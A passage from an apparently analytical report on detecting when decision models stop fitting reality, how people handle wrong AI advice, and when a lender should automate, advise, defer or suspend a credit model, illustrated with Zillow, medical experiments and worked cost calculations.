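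On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by $304 million, about $31,000 for each one bought that quarter, and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the following quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton explained that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout*, 2021).

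Everyone at Zillow knew about the pandemic. The company seems to have gone wrong by guessing which way prices would move, and then by becoming confident after a few good months. It would have done better to conclude only that past data no longer showed how far prices could move in six months. That was true in both the freeze and the boom, and it was a reason to buy fewer homes. But most of this account comes from Zillow, which had an interest in blaming the market. Analysts told Fortune that the company had believed its own inflated numbers and overpaid. The published figures don't separate the losses caused by bad forecasts from those caused by the decision to buy so quickly based on them.

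In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks, and more than a third reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The true share may be higher, because a bank that did not yet know which loans would be repaid could easily have missed the damage.

Past crises are of limited help in recognising a new one. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) traces all of them to institutions borrowing too much, everyone rushing for cash under stress, and nobody being able to see what risks the others are carrying. But the details differ each time, and regulators usually learn which data mattered only afterwards. Beforehand, they face a near-infinite number of signals, most of them false alarms. *The AI Revolution* (2023) points out that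 many financial datasets contain no extreme events, so a model trained on them has no examples of a crisis to learn from.

The invented lender therefore can't list the crises it will face, but it has already listed its model's assumptions in its limits of use. When something happens in the world, an officer can ask whether it makes any of those assumptions false.

### A test for a claimed regime change

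Anyone who claims that the model no longer applies should be able to name four things:

1. **The mechanism:** what happened, and how it changes the inputs or the outcomes.
2. **The assumption:** which of the model's assumptions is now false.
3. **The cases:** which cases the change affects and which it leaves alone.
4. **The refutation:** what observation, by what date, would show that the claim is wrong.

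The table applies the test to Michigan's decision and to the invented lender when energy prices rise. The first two entries for Michigan follow the letter's reasoning, and the other two are points the hospital could have added.

| Part | Michigan, April 2020 | Invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A new virus causes fever without a bacterial infection | Energy prices double and wipe out the profits of firms that use a lot of it |
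| Assumption | Fever points to bacterial sepsis as often as before | A credit score carries the same risk as in 2024 |
| Cases | Patients with known or suspected COVID-19 | Restaurants, bakeries and launderettes, 250 of the 1,000 applications |
| Refutation | In a sample of new alerts, bacterial sepsis is as common as before | Within two weeks, fewer than 10 of 40 such borrowers turn out to be paying the new price |

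The mechanism lets colleagues check the officer's reasoning even if they lack the officer's experience. Naming the assumption helps exclude events that are real but irrelevant to the model. For example, a change in parking rules may inconvenience every shop owner in town without affecting whether any of them repays a loan.

Naming the cases limits the damage if the claim is wrong, because the model can keep advising on the other 750 applications. It also provides a comparison, since energy prices are probably not the cause if missed payments later rise just as much among shops that use little energy.

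People are most likely to leave out what would refute the claim. The lender can telephone 40 borrowers within days, long before any of them default. If most have fixed-price energy contracts, the price rise has not reached them yet and the claim fails for now. If most are paying the new price, the claim has passed a fair test, though the lender still doesn't know how many firms will default. It can check again three months after lending, when the first missed payments appear.

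Builder's report on Zillow quoted a housing economist as saying "COVID broke our models". By the standard above, this claim is incomplete because it names an event but no assumption, and no finding could prove it wrong.

Some true warnings will fail the test at first. A nurse can notice that there are too many alerts without knowing why. The model's owner should treat such a report as a reason to look for a mechanism rather than dismiss it for lacking one.

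### What to watch for

Finlayson and colleagues group the common causes of shift in medicine into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives documented examples, many of them foreseeable. When the US government introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. When American hospitals and insurers moved to a new system of diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care lost accuracy after a software change because the new program recorded identical measurements differently.

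All three changes had a start date known to the people who ordered or installed them, but perhaps not to the people responsible for the models. A watch list addresses this by assigning each kind of event to someone who is likely to hear of it early.

| Kind of event | Example for the invented lender | Assumption at risk | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New insolvency rules let owners walk away from debts | A credit score carries the same risk | Legal team |
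| Policy | The lender stops asking for personal guarantees | Past default rates reflect current rules | Head of lending |
| Product | Five-year loans replace two-year ones | Short loans show how long ones will turn out | Product manager |
| Supplier | The credit bureau changes its formula | A score of 600 means what it used to | Data team |
| Competitor | A rival stops lending to weak firms | Rivals still serve weak firms | Sales staff |
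| Disease or other shock | An outbreak closes restaurants | Last year's turnover predicts this year's | Loan officers |
| Gaming | Applicants buy dormant companies with old accounts | Two years of accounts mean two years of trading | Loan officers |

Gaming deserves particular attention because using the model encourages it. Once brokers learn that two years of accounts improve the odds of a loan, they can advise clients how to obtain such accounts. The inputs then look better than before, as credit scores did under forbearance, and the only warning may come from an officer who notices that a café with two years of accounts actually opened last month.

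The owner reviews the list every month in a short meeting with the people named in the last column. Most events will leave every assumption intact. If an event breaks one, someone writes out the four-part claim the same day.

### From a report to a decision

Front-line staff often notice problems first, but they won't keep reporting them if nothing happens. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to speak up when the model's predictions clash with their judgement, or when their practice has recently changed. The committee in charge must make reporting easy and tell people what it did about their concerns.

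An officer at the invented lender fills in a form with three lines: the application numbers, what looks wrong, and a possible cause if the officer can think of one. The owner replies within one working day. The owner must investigate after two reports of the same problem in a week, even if neither suggests a cause.

Such reports are biased towards errors that people can see. The nurses at Michigan noticed the excess alerts because each one interrupted their work. If the model had issued too few alerts instead, the missed patients would have been spread across wards and shifts, and staff might have taken much longer to see a pattern. The committee can correct for this by asking each ward every week which patients developed sepsis without an alert. The lender can ask its officers which good firms the model recommended refusing.

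Any employee of the lender may submit a claim of regime change, but only the model's owner or the deputy may declare one. Either can do so alone and must answer the claim by the end of the next working day. The head of sales may object but can't delay the decision. A declaration lapses after two weeks unless a second person, who did not make the claim, confirms that the claim has passed the check its author proposed.

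The time limit greatly lowers the cost of a mistake. Suppose a declaration means that officers decide all 1,000 applications unaided, with an error rate of 10%. If nothing has really changed, the model would have erred on only 8%, so two weeks without it cost about 10 extra errors. If the model's error rate has really risen to 11%, ignoring the claim costs 10 extra errors a month until the statistical alarm goes off 14 months later, or 140 in all. If the two-week check gives the right answer, and the change has not made the officers less accurate too, a declaration pays whenever the chance that the claim is true exceeds

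10 / (10 + 140) ≈ 7%.

Without the check, a mistaken declaration could last the full 14 months and cause 280 errors, so the claim would need a two-thirds chance of being true to justify acting on it. A lender that can test claims quickly can therefore reasonably act on weak ones.

The owner also logs every claim, including the rejected ones, with the proposed check and its result. Four claims a year would give only 20 in five years, but even that might show that one manager has claimed a regime change six times and been right once.

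## How people perform when the advice goes wrong

Until an alarm goes off or someone declares a regime change, the invented lender's officers still see the model's recommendations when they decide cases. Making the model advisory only should protect applicants, because officers can reject bad recommendations. Researchers have tested how well people catch bad recommendations by giving them deliberately wrong advice and, in one case, by studying a real system after a fault had corrupted its scores.

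### Doctors with a failing adviser

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people, from final-year medical students to senior physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system appeared to give a recommendation on each. Participants read that the system had been right 96% of the time in testing, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that they got worse after every ten recordings.

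Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first answered unaided, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers show how well people did on the same recordings without help.

| Recordings | Correct recommendations | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60%, but below the unaided rate |
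| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50%, but below the unaided rate |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, below the unaided rate |

The unaided rate did not change significantly over the four sets, though Schlicker and colleagues plot it without printing its values. Participants could therefore still judge the later recordings. Once the system began to fail, they did better than they would have by accepting every recommendation, but worse than by ignoring the system.

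Every recommendation in the last set was wrong, so every wrong answer agreed with the system. Participants answered wrongly 42% of the time, though they would have got some of those recordings wrong without advice.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

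Answering first did not help overall. In the last set, participants who answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The answer-first group also became less confident in their unaided answers as the system got worse, although those answers stayed just as accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system.

Doubting themselves was reasonable, given what they had read about the system. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings unaided, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the system's. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. If the system is right 96% of the time, the chance that it is right in a disagreement is

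(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 86%.

If the system's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the chance that it is right when it disagrees with the doctor is only 20%. A doctor who still believes this chance is 96% will defer in the cases where deferring does the most harm. The number of disagreements gives some warning, but not much at first. This doctor would disagree with the system on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the second ten, five of the third and eight of the last. The difference between three and five in ten could easily be random.

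The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were still students. The sets always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected how people used the advice. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the results for that set combine the effects of bad advice and mismatched pictures. Doctors on a ward would know more about each patient, which should help them, but they would also be busier.

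### Chess players and a sudden drop in quality

In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published data on 100 people who each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw an AI system's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. For one group, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth puzzle.

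Liu (2026) reanalysed the results in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In the ten puzzles before the change, this group's final moves were correct 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 21% in the next five puzzles, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, then rose to 33% in the last five. The accuracy of the moves they chose before seeing the suggestions did not fall similarly.

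Of the 48 players whose starting scores were high enough for the comparison, only 4 got back to 90% of that score in the last five puzzles. That standard is demanding because good suggestions had helped them reach their starting scores. Some of the fall from 70% to 21% came from losing that help. The heart-sound experiment provides better evidence of harm because it compares people with their own unaided performance.

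### Two measures of reliance

A person can resist bad advice by recognising it, or by ignoring all advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures to tell these apart, both of which require people to answer before and after they see the advice.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both. Cases where the first answer matches the advice count towards neither measure because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, it is impossible to tell from them whether the person relied on the advice.

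Suppose the hypothetical lender's officers write down an answer before they see the recommendation. Out of 1,000 applications, only the officers are wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 20. If RAIR is 50%, the officers switch to the right answer on 40 of the 80. If RSR is 60%, they switch to the wrong answer on 24 of the 60. Their errors fall from 100 to 84.

Now suppose the model gets worse on applications that the officers judge correctly, while the officers use its advice as before.

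| Model's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Officers' final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 40 | 24 | 84 |
| 11% | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 16% | 40 | 56 | 116 |

The advice starts to do harm when the model's error rate passes 12%. This threshold is higher than the officers' own error rate of 10% because a model that is less accurate than its users can still correct some of their errors. Officers who were better at telling good advice from bad could benefit from an even less accurate model.

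Liu calculated both measures for two earlier experiments, one on art and one on dermatology. The art study had 244 participants without special expertise, and the dermatology study had 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field. Each person made 24 judgements, five of them with wrong advice.

| Measure | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
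| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| RAIR | 31% | 10% |
| RSR | 67% | 85% |

The professionals lost less accuracy to bad advice, but they also accepted few useful corrections. Neither group seems to have been good at telling good advice from bad. In the art study, people corrected a wrong answer after right advice 31% of the time and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 33% of the time. In the dermatology study, the figures were 10% and 15%. These comparisons are rough because the images differed and each person saw only five wrong recommendations. But the art participants who did best against wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right, as we would expect if many of them were just more stubborn.

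People did somewhat better in other experiments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu also reanalysed, wrong advice lowered accuracy only from 47% to 46%. People did badly on the more complex trips, but mostly because they had been wrong before they saw the advice. A researcher who didn't have those first answers could easily have blamed the AI system.

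### Automation bias in medicine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical examples of people following wrong advice and of people missing problems that a system failed to flag. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median detection rate for cancers that an automated system failed to flag was 71% without the system and 39% with it.

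People can be just as susceptible to bad advice from other people. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing a failing model's advice with that of a confident but mistaken colleague might therefore do little good.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

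Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The flawed recommendations also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

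As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless. It also had no group without AI advice, so we can't tell how much the flawed recommendations misled physicians and how much they merely failed to give the help that the other group received.

### When the evidence contradicts the system

Physicians in the Pakistan trial did not learn how their patients fared, whereas doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) saw whether the patient recovered immediately after each decision. Each doctor decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

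The first experiment, with 105 doctors, used an effective drug. Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% without it. The second, with 118 doctors, used an ineffective drug, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each class of patient. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

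| Experiment and class of patient | Share given the drug | Average rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The doctors' own decisions made the evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment, at the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only 14 of the others. This difference arises solely because doctors gave an effective drug to fewer of the others, but it looks like proof that the classification was right. In the second experiment, each doctor withheld the drug from only about seven "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw few of the recoveries without it that would have shown it was unnecessary.

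Vinas and colleagues recruited their doctors online, gave them only the classification and the outcomes, and did not tell them whether anyone had tested the AI system. Doctors who knew the system was experimental, or who could examine real patients, might have questioned it sooner.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records. The county later discovered that a fault had been giving the model wrong inputs, often zeros instead of the real values.

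*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that the model should have produced. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range, which suggests that the screeners chose well.

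Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. The system marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Screeners investigated 57% of the calls marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked calls. Some of the families in the mistakenly marked calls may have needed a visit anyway.

The errors in the scores were often small. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as right if it matched what the model would have calculated from the correct inputs, so a right score could still be a poor guide to a child's safety. The results also do not show that screeners knew which scores were wrong. They may just have given weight to what the caller told them.

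No screener seems to have discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected it if the system had shown them the inputs behind each score. People can therefore correct a system's errors case by case without realising that it is broken, and the errors they miss will continue until someone finds the cause.

### Unfamiliar cases

People may also have an advantage when cases differ from those the model learned from. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. The unfamiliar cases were defendants whose ages, or biographies whose lengths, differed from those in the model's training data. The table shows how often unaided people and the model alone were right.

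| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: model | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of release? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead over people shrank in all three tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, however, people also got worse, and their accuracy of about 55% was not much better than a coin toss. People with access to the model's predictions never did significantly better than the model alone, even on unfamiliar cases.

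In the first task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the cases were unfamiliar. The answers of people who never saw the predictions also matched them less often on those cases, so at least part of the drop must have come from differences between people's own guesses and the model's errors, not from people becoming more critical. In the profession task, people who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. In the earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin, people relied on the model more when cases were unfamiliar.

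### What may explain the different results

These studies differ in many ways, so they cannot show which difference matters most. The screeners most plausibly succeeded because they had information the fault had not affected. They heard the call and could look up the correct records. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little beyond the recording. Like the screeners, the car-loan underwriters in Khoei's study had something to add, since they discounted credit scores that forbearance had inflated.

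An officer's information helps only if it is unaffected by the failure. If the lender's accounts supplier sends turnover in thousands and the officer sees the same figure the model receives, the officer may conclude that the firm is tiny and agree with the model. Calling the owner would reveal the mistake.

Independent information also helps people notice errors. A caller's description of an injured child clearly conflicts with a low risk score, while an unremarkable call conflicts less obviously with a high one. This may be why screeners corrected underestimates more reliably than overestimates.

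Without such information, people may not notice even large errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment of this kind in which 292 students predicted other people's maths results from short profiles, with recommendations from a statistical model or from other people. Students who could adjust the recommendations were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones. When they did change one with a large error, they tended to adjust it by less.

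Warning signs do not always help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice from a system that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see the system's separate result from each source. They followed the advice more often when the two results agreed, although it was no more accurate in those cases. When the results conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

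Feedback probably helped the chess players, who learned at once whether a move was right and began to recover within ten puzzles. It was not enough for the doctors in the drug experiments, who had to compare recovery rates with and without treatment across two classes of patient. The lender's officers get even worse feedback. They wait a year for each outcome and never learn about the firms they refused, so they can't be expected to adapt as the chess players did.

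Too much feedback about errors can cause the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes stopped using it, even though it was more accurate than they were. A loan officer who remembers one large default may reject good recommendations for months.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Experience reduced the harm in the mammography study but made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, and the doctors in the drug experiments had practised for more than ten years on average. Experience of doing the same task without the system may matter more. The Allegheny screeners had this because they had worked on the hotline before the scores were introduced, but an officer who joins the lender after the model's launch will not have it.

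Even experienced staff may lose some of their skill. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists who look for adenomas, which are precancerous growths in the bowel. Before their hospitals introduced AI assistance, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they carried out without AI. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall. Still, the lender measured its officers' 10% error rate before they began to work with the model, so it should not assume that they could still achieve that rate several years later.

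## Choosing between automation, advice and suspension, and restoring authority

Suppose the invented lender's advisory model did well enough that the lender let it decide applications alone, and then an alarm goes off. The lender can leave the model in charge, return it to advisory use, or suspend it. The best choice depends on how likely it is that conditions have really changed, and on how often people are wrong with and without the model's advice.

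### The expected cost of each option

In normal conditions, the model errs on 8% of cases. Officers who see its recommendations err on 9%, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Without the recommendations, officers now err on 15%, up from 10% before the model's launch, because they have lost practice. In a severe shift, the lender expects error rates of 30% for the model, 22% for officers who see its recommendations and 18% for officers who don't. These three figures are guesses, and some of the calculations below change them.

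A wrong decision costs $1,000 on average across bad loans and wrong refusals. A review costs $20 of an officer's time. In normal conditions, an unaided officer is wrong in 15% of cases, so the average cost per case is $170 (15% of $1,000, plus $20).

| Option | Error rate, normal | Cost per case, normal | Error rate, severe shift | Cost per case, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision | 8% | $80 | 30% | $300 |
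| Advisory only | 9% | $110 | 22% | $240 |
| Suspension | 15% | $170 | 18% | $200 |

Let p be the probability that a severe shift has happened. The expected costs per case, in dollars, are

automation: 80(1 − p) + 300p = 80 + 220p

advice: 110(1 − p) + 240p = 110 + 130p

suspension: 170(1 − p) + 200p = 170 + 30p.

Automation and advice cost the same when 90p = 30, so automation is cheapest while p is below 1/3. Advice and suspension cost the same when 100p = 60, so suspension is cheapest once p exceeds 0.6. Between 1/3 and 0.6, the lender should make the model advisory only.

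If the lender knew which conditions it was in, it would always choose automation or suspension, because one of them is the cheapest option in each column of the table. Advice is the best choice when the lender is unsure enough about the conditions, because it does tolerably well in both.

### From an alarm to a probability

An alarm indicates that something looks unusual, but the lender needs the probability of a severe shift to apply the rule. Bayes' theorem gives this probability and is easiest to use with odds. The lender multiplies the odds of a severe shift before the alarm by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate to get the odds after the alarm.

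Suppose the lender puts the chance of a severe shift at 5% before any alarm, or odds of 1 to 19. Its monitor detects 80% of severe shifts and has a 5% false-alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 16, raising them to 16 to 19, or a probability of 46%. At that probability, advice costs $169 per case, compared with $181 for automation and $184 for suspension. A second, independent alarm of the same quality multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising the probability to 93%, well past the threshold for suspension.

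The right response depends as much on the starting probability of a severe shift as on the monitor. If severe shifts are rarer and the lender starts from 1%, one alarm raises the probability only to 14%, and automation remains cheapest. If a new insolvency law has just come into force and the model's owner puts the chance of a severe shift at 20%, one alarm raises it to 80%, and the lender should go straight to suspension. The lender can therefore combine outside knowledge and statistical alarms in one calculation.

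The 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic for most input monitors, because an alarm counts as false whenever there is no severe shift, even if it correctly reports a harmless change such as florists replacing bakers. If harmless changes raise the rate to 20%, one alarm multiplies the odds of a severe shift by only 4, which brings the probability to 17%.

The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. Two monitors that read the same applications will often react to the same harmless event. Suppose the second monitor repeats 60% of the first's false alarms and 90% of its correct detections of a severe shift. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 16. The probability rises from 46% to 56%, and advice is still the cheapest option. The lender would learn more from a different source of evidence, such as phoning 40 borrowers or counting missed payments three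 months after lending.

### What moves the thresholds

Many shifts are milder than the severe one. Suppose that in a mild shift the model errs on 20% of cases, officers with advice on 15% and unaided officers on 17%. The costs are $200, $170 and $190 respectively. Giving officers the model's advice is therefore the cheapest option, even when the lender is certain that the mild shift has occurred and although the model is now less accurate than unaided officers.

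If m is the probability of a mild shift and s is the probability of a severe one, advice is better than automation when 2m + 3s is more than 1, and suspension is better than advice when 2m + 5s is more than 3. After two independent alarms, the probability of some shift is 93%. If a third of that probability is for a severe shift, 2m + 5s is about 2.8, and the lender should keep the advice. If half is, 2m + 5s is about 3.3, and the lender should suspend the advice.

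The next table returns to the choice between normal conditions and a severe shift, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Automation cheapest below | Suspension cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 33% | 60% |
| Each error costs $10,000 | 13% | 60% |
| An unaided review costs $50 | 33% | 90% |
| Unaided officers err on 20% in a severe shift | 33% | 75% |
| Unaided officers err on 22% in a severe shift | 33% | Never |

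**Irreversible harm** increases the loss from each error, by an assumed factor of ten in the second row. The cost of a review then matters little, so the lender should bring officers back at a much lower probability of a shift. The threshold for suspension doesn't move, because officers review every case on both sides of it. A greater loss per error is therefore a reason for human review, but not by itself a reason to hide the recommendation from the reviewers.

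Average cost may be the wrong measure when a single mistake could be ruinous or fatal. An organisation that wanted to limit the worst outcome would compare the highest cost per case under automation ($300), advice ($240) and suspension ($200), and choose suspension. It could instead limit its regret, the extra cost of its choice over what would have been best. Regret can reach $100 per case for automation, $90 for suspension and $40 for advice. This is a fair argument for advice when nobody can put a sensible probability on a shift.

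**Scarce reviewers** weaken the case for suspension. An unaided decision takes 20 minutes and an advised one takes eight, so if the advised review costs $20, the unaided one should cost $50. This correction alone raises the threshold for suspension to 90% (third row). Suspension is even harder to justify when officers don't have time to review every case. Suppose a severe shift is certain, only one officer is available, for 120 hours a month, and the model decides the cases the officer can't reach. With advice, the officer can review 900 cases and save $60 on each, or $54,000. Without it, the officer can review 360 and save $70 on each, or about $25,000. The lender can avoid this trade-off by pausing new applications, as its fallback plan allows, but a hospital can't turn away sick patients.

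**Uncertainty about human error rates** affects the case for suspension most. The lender has never seen its officers work unaided in a severe shift, so their assumed error rate of 18% is only a guess. If it considers 14%, 18% and 34% equally likely, the average is 22% and suspension has no advantage over advice at any probability. An organisation that doesn't know how well its people judge unaided therefore has little basis for suspending a system that still gives some useful advice.

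The error rate of officers with advice is also uncertain, since it depends on how they respond when the model is wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with two sentiment tasks and one set of questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Teams of a person and an AI system were more accurate on average than either alone. They beat unaided people by 6, 11 and 25 percentage points on the items the AI got right, but did worse than unaided people on all 23 items it got wrong.

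The averages imply a loss of 11 to 14 points on those 23 items. If people kept using the advice the same way as the AI got worse, the advice would stop helping them once the AI's accuracy fell below about 64% and 54% on the sentiment tasks, and 37% on the law questions. The law figure is low because unaided people answered only 58% of those questions correctly, and bad advice does least harm, relative to no advice, where people do poorly on their own.

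### Handing over single cases

So far the lender has treated all 1,000 applications alike. It could instead use the model's decisions only where its confidence is high and pass the rest to officers, which researchers call deferral. Suppose the model has high confidence on 800 applications and errs on 5% of them, and has low confidence on the other 200 and errs on 20%. The model alone would make 80 errors, as before. If officers decide the 200 low-confidence cases without a recommendation and err on 15%, total errors fall to 70. Including the 200 reviews, the cost is $74 per application, less than any other option in normal conditions.

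Suppose that in a severe shift the model errs on 30% of both groups, so its confidence no longer helps predict its errors. It makes 240 errors on the 800 cases it keeps, the officers make 36 on the cases deferred to them, and the cost is $280 per application. Deferral is then slightly better than full automation but far worse than suspension. The expected cost of deferral is 74 + 206p dollars per application, which is lower than that of advice until p reaches 47%. After one alarm, p is 46% and the two cost almost the same.

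Deferral works well for unusual cases when conditions are stable, such as a travelling circus applying for a loan. If a change affects one recognisable group, the lender can defer that whole group, as with the claim about energy prices, where the model still advised on 750 of the 1,000 applications. If the change could affect any application, the lender has to reduce the model's authority over all of them.

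Because the model computes its confidence from the inputs, a concept shift can leave that confidence unchanged, just as it can fail to trigger input monitors. A restaurant with good accounts still gets a 3% risk estimate, so the model doesn't pass it to an officer.

A new kind of applicant can even make a model more confident. Many credit models use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs into a score z and reports a risk of

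1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a typical good payer has z = −2, a risk of 12%. A firm whose inputs lie twice as far in the same direction has z = −4 and a risk of 1.8%, and one four times as far has z = −8 and a risk of 0.03%. The training data may include no firm like the last one, yet the model rates it among the safest. A separate check on how far a case lies from the training data would flag this firm, but not the restaurant.

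Adjusting the threshold for deferral controls how many cases reach a reviewer, but picking the right cases requires an informative score. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) tests methods that choose which of a language model's answers a person should review. In one experiment the questions moved from science through health and the humanities to law, and in another they moved from well-known subjects to obscure ones. The methods kept adjusting their thresholds and held the rate of false positives fairly steady. But a method that scored answers at random still missed more of the answers that needed attention than methods with informative scores.

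People can also write deferral rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. It must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. The Utah Department of Commerce calls these rules hard stops. They still work when the model's estimates are wrong, provided the system detects the facts that trigger them. The invented lender might set a hard stop for any application from a firm that has lost its largest customer.

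Deferral assumes that the system is allowed to decide some cases. Where a person has to decide every case, the lender can still choose when to show a recommendation. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, note that people spend time and effort reconciling contradictory advice with their own judgement, and that those who get too much of it may start to ignore all advice. Their method, TeamRules, learns where advice would improve the final decision enough to justify that time and effort. It gives no advice if none of its rules covers the case or if the person would probably reject the advice. They tested it with simulated people, so we don't know how well real experts would respond.

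A method like this also depends on past data. If the lender's model and its officers make unrelated errors, the model is right in 67% of their disagreements under normal conditions, so contradicting the officer is usually worthwhile. In a severe shift, it is right in only 34%. A system that had learned to give advice mainly when it disagreed with the officer would then be advising in the cases where it was most likely to mislead.

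### Combining people and models on a new topic

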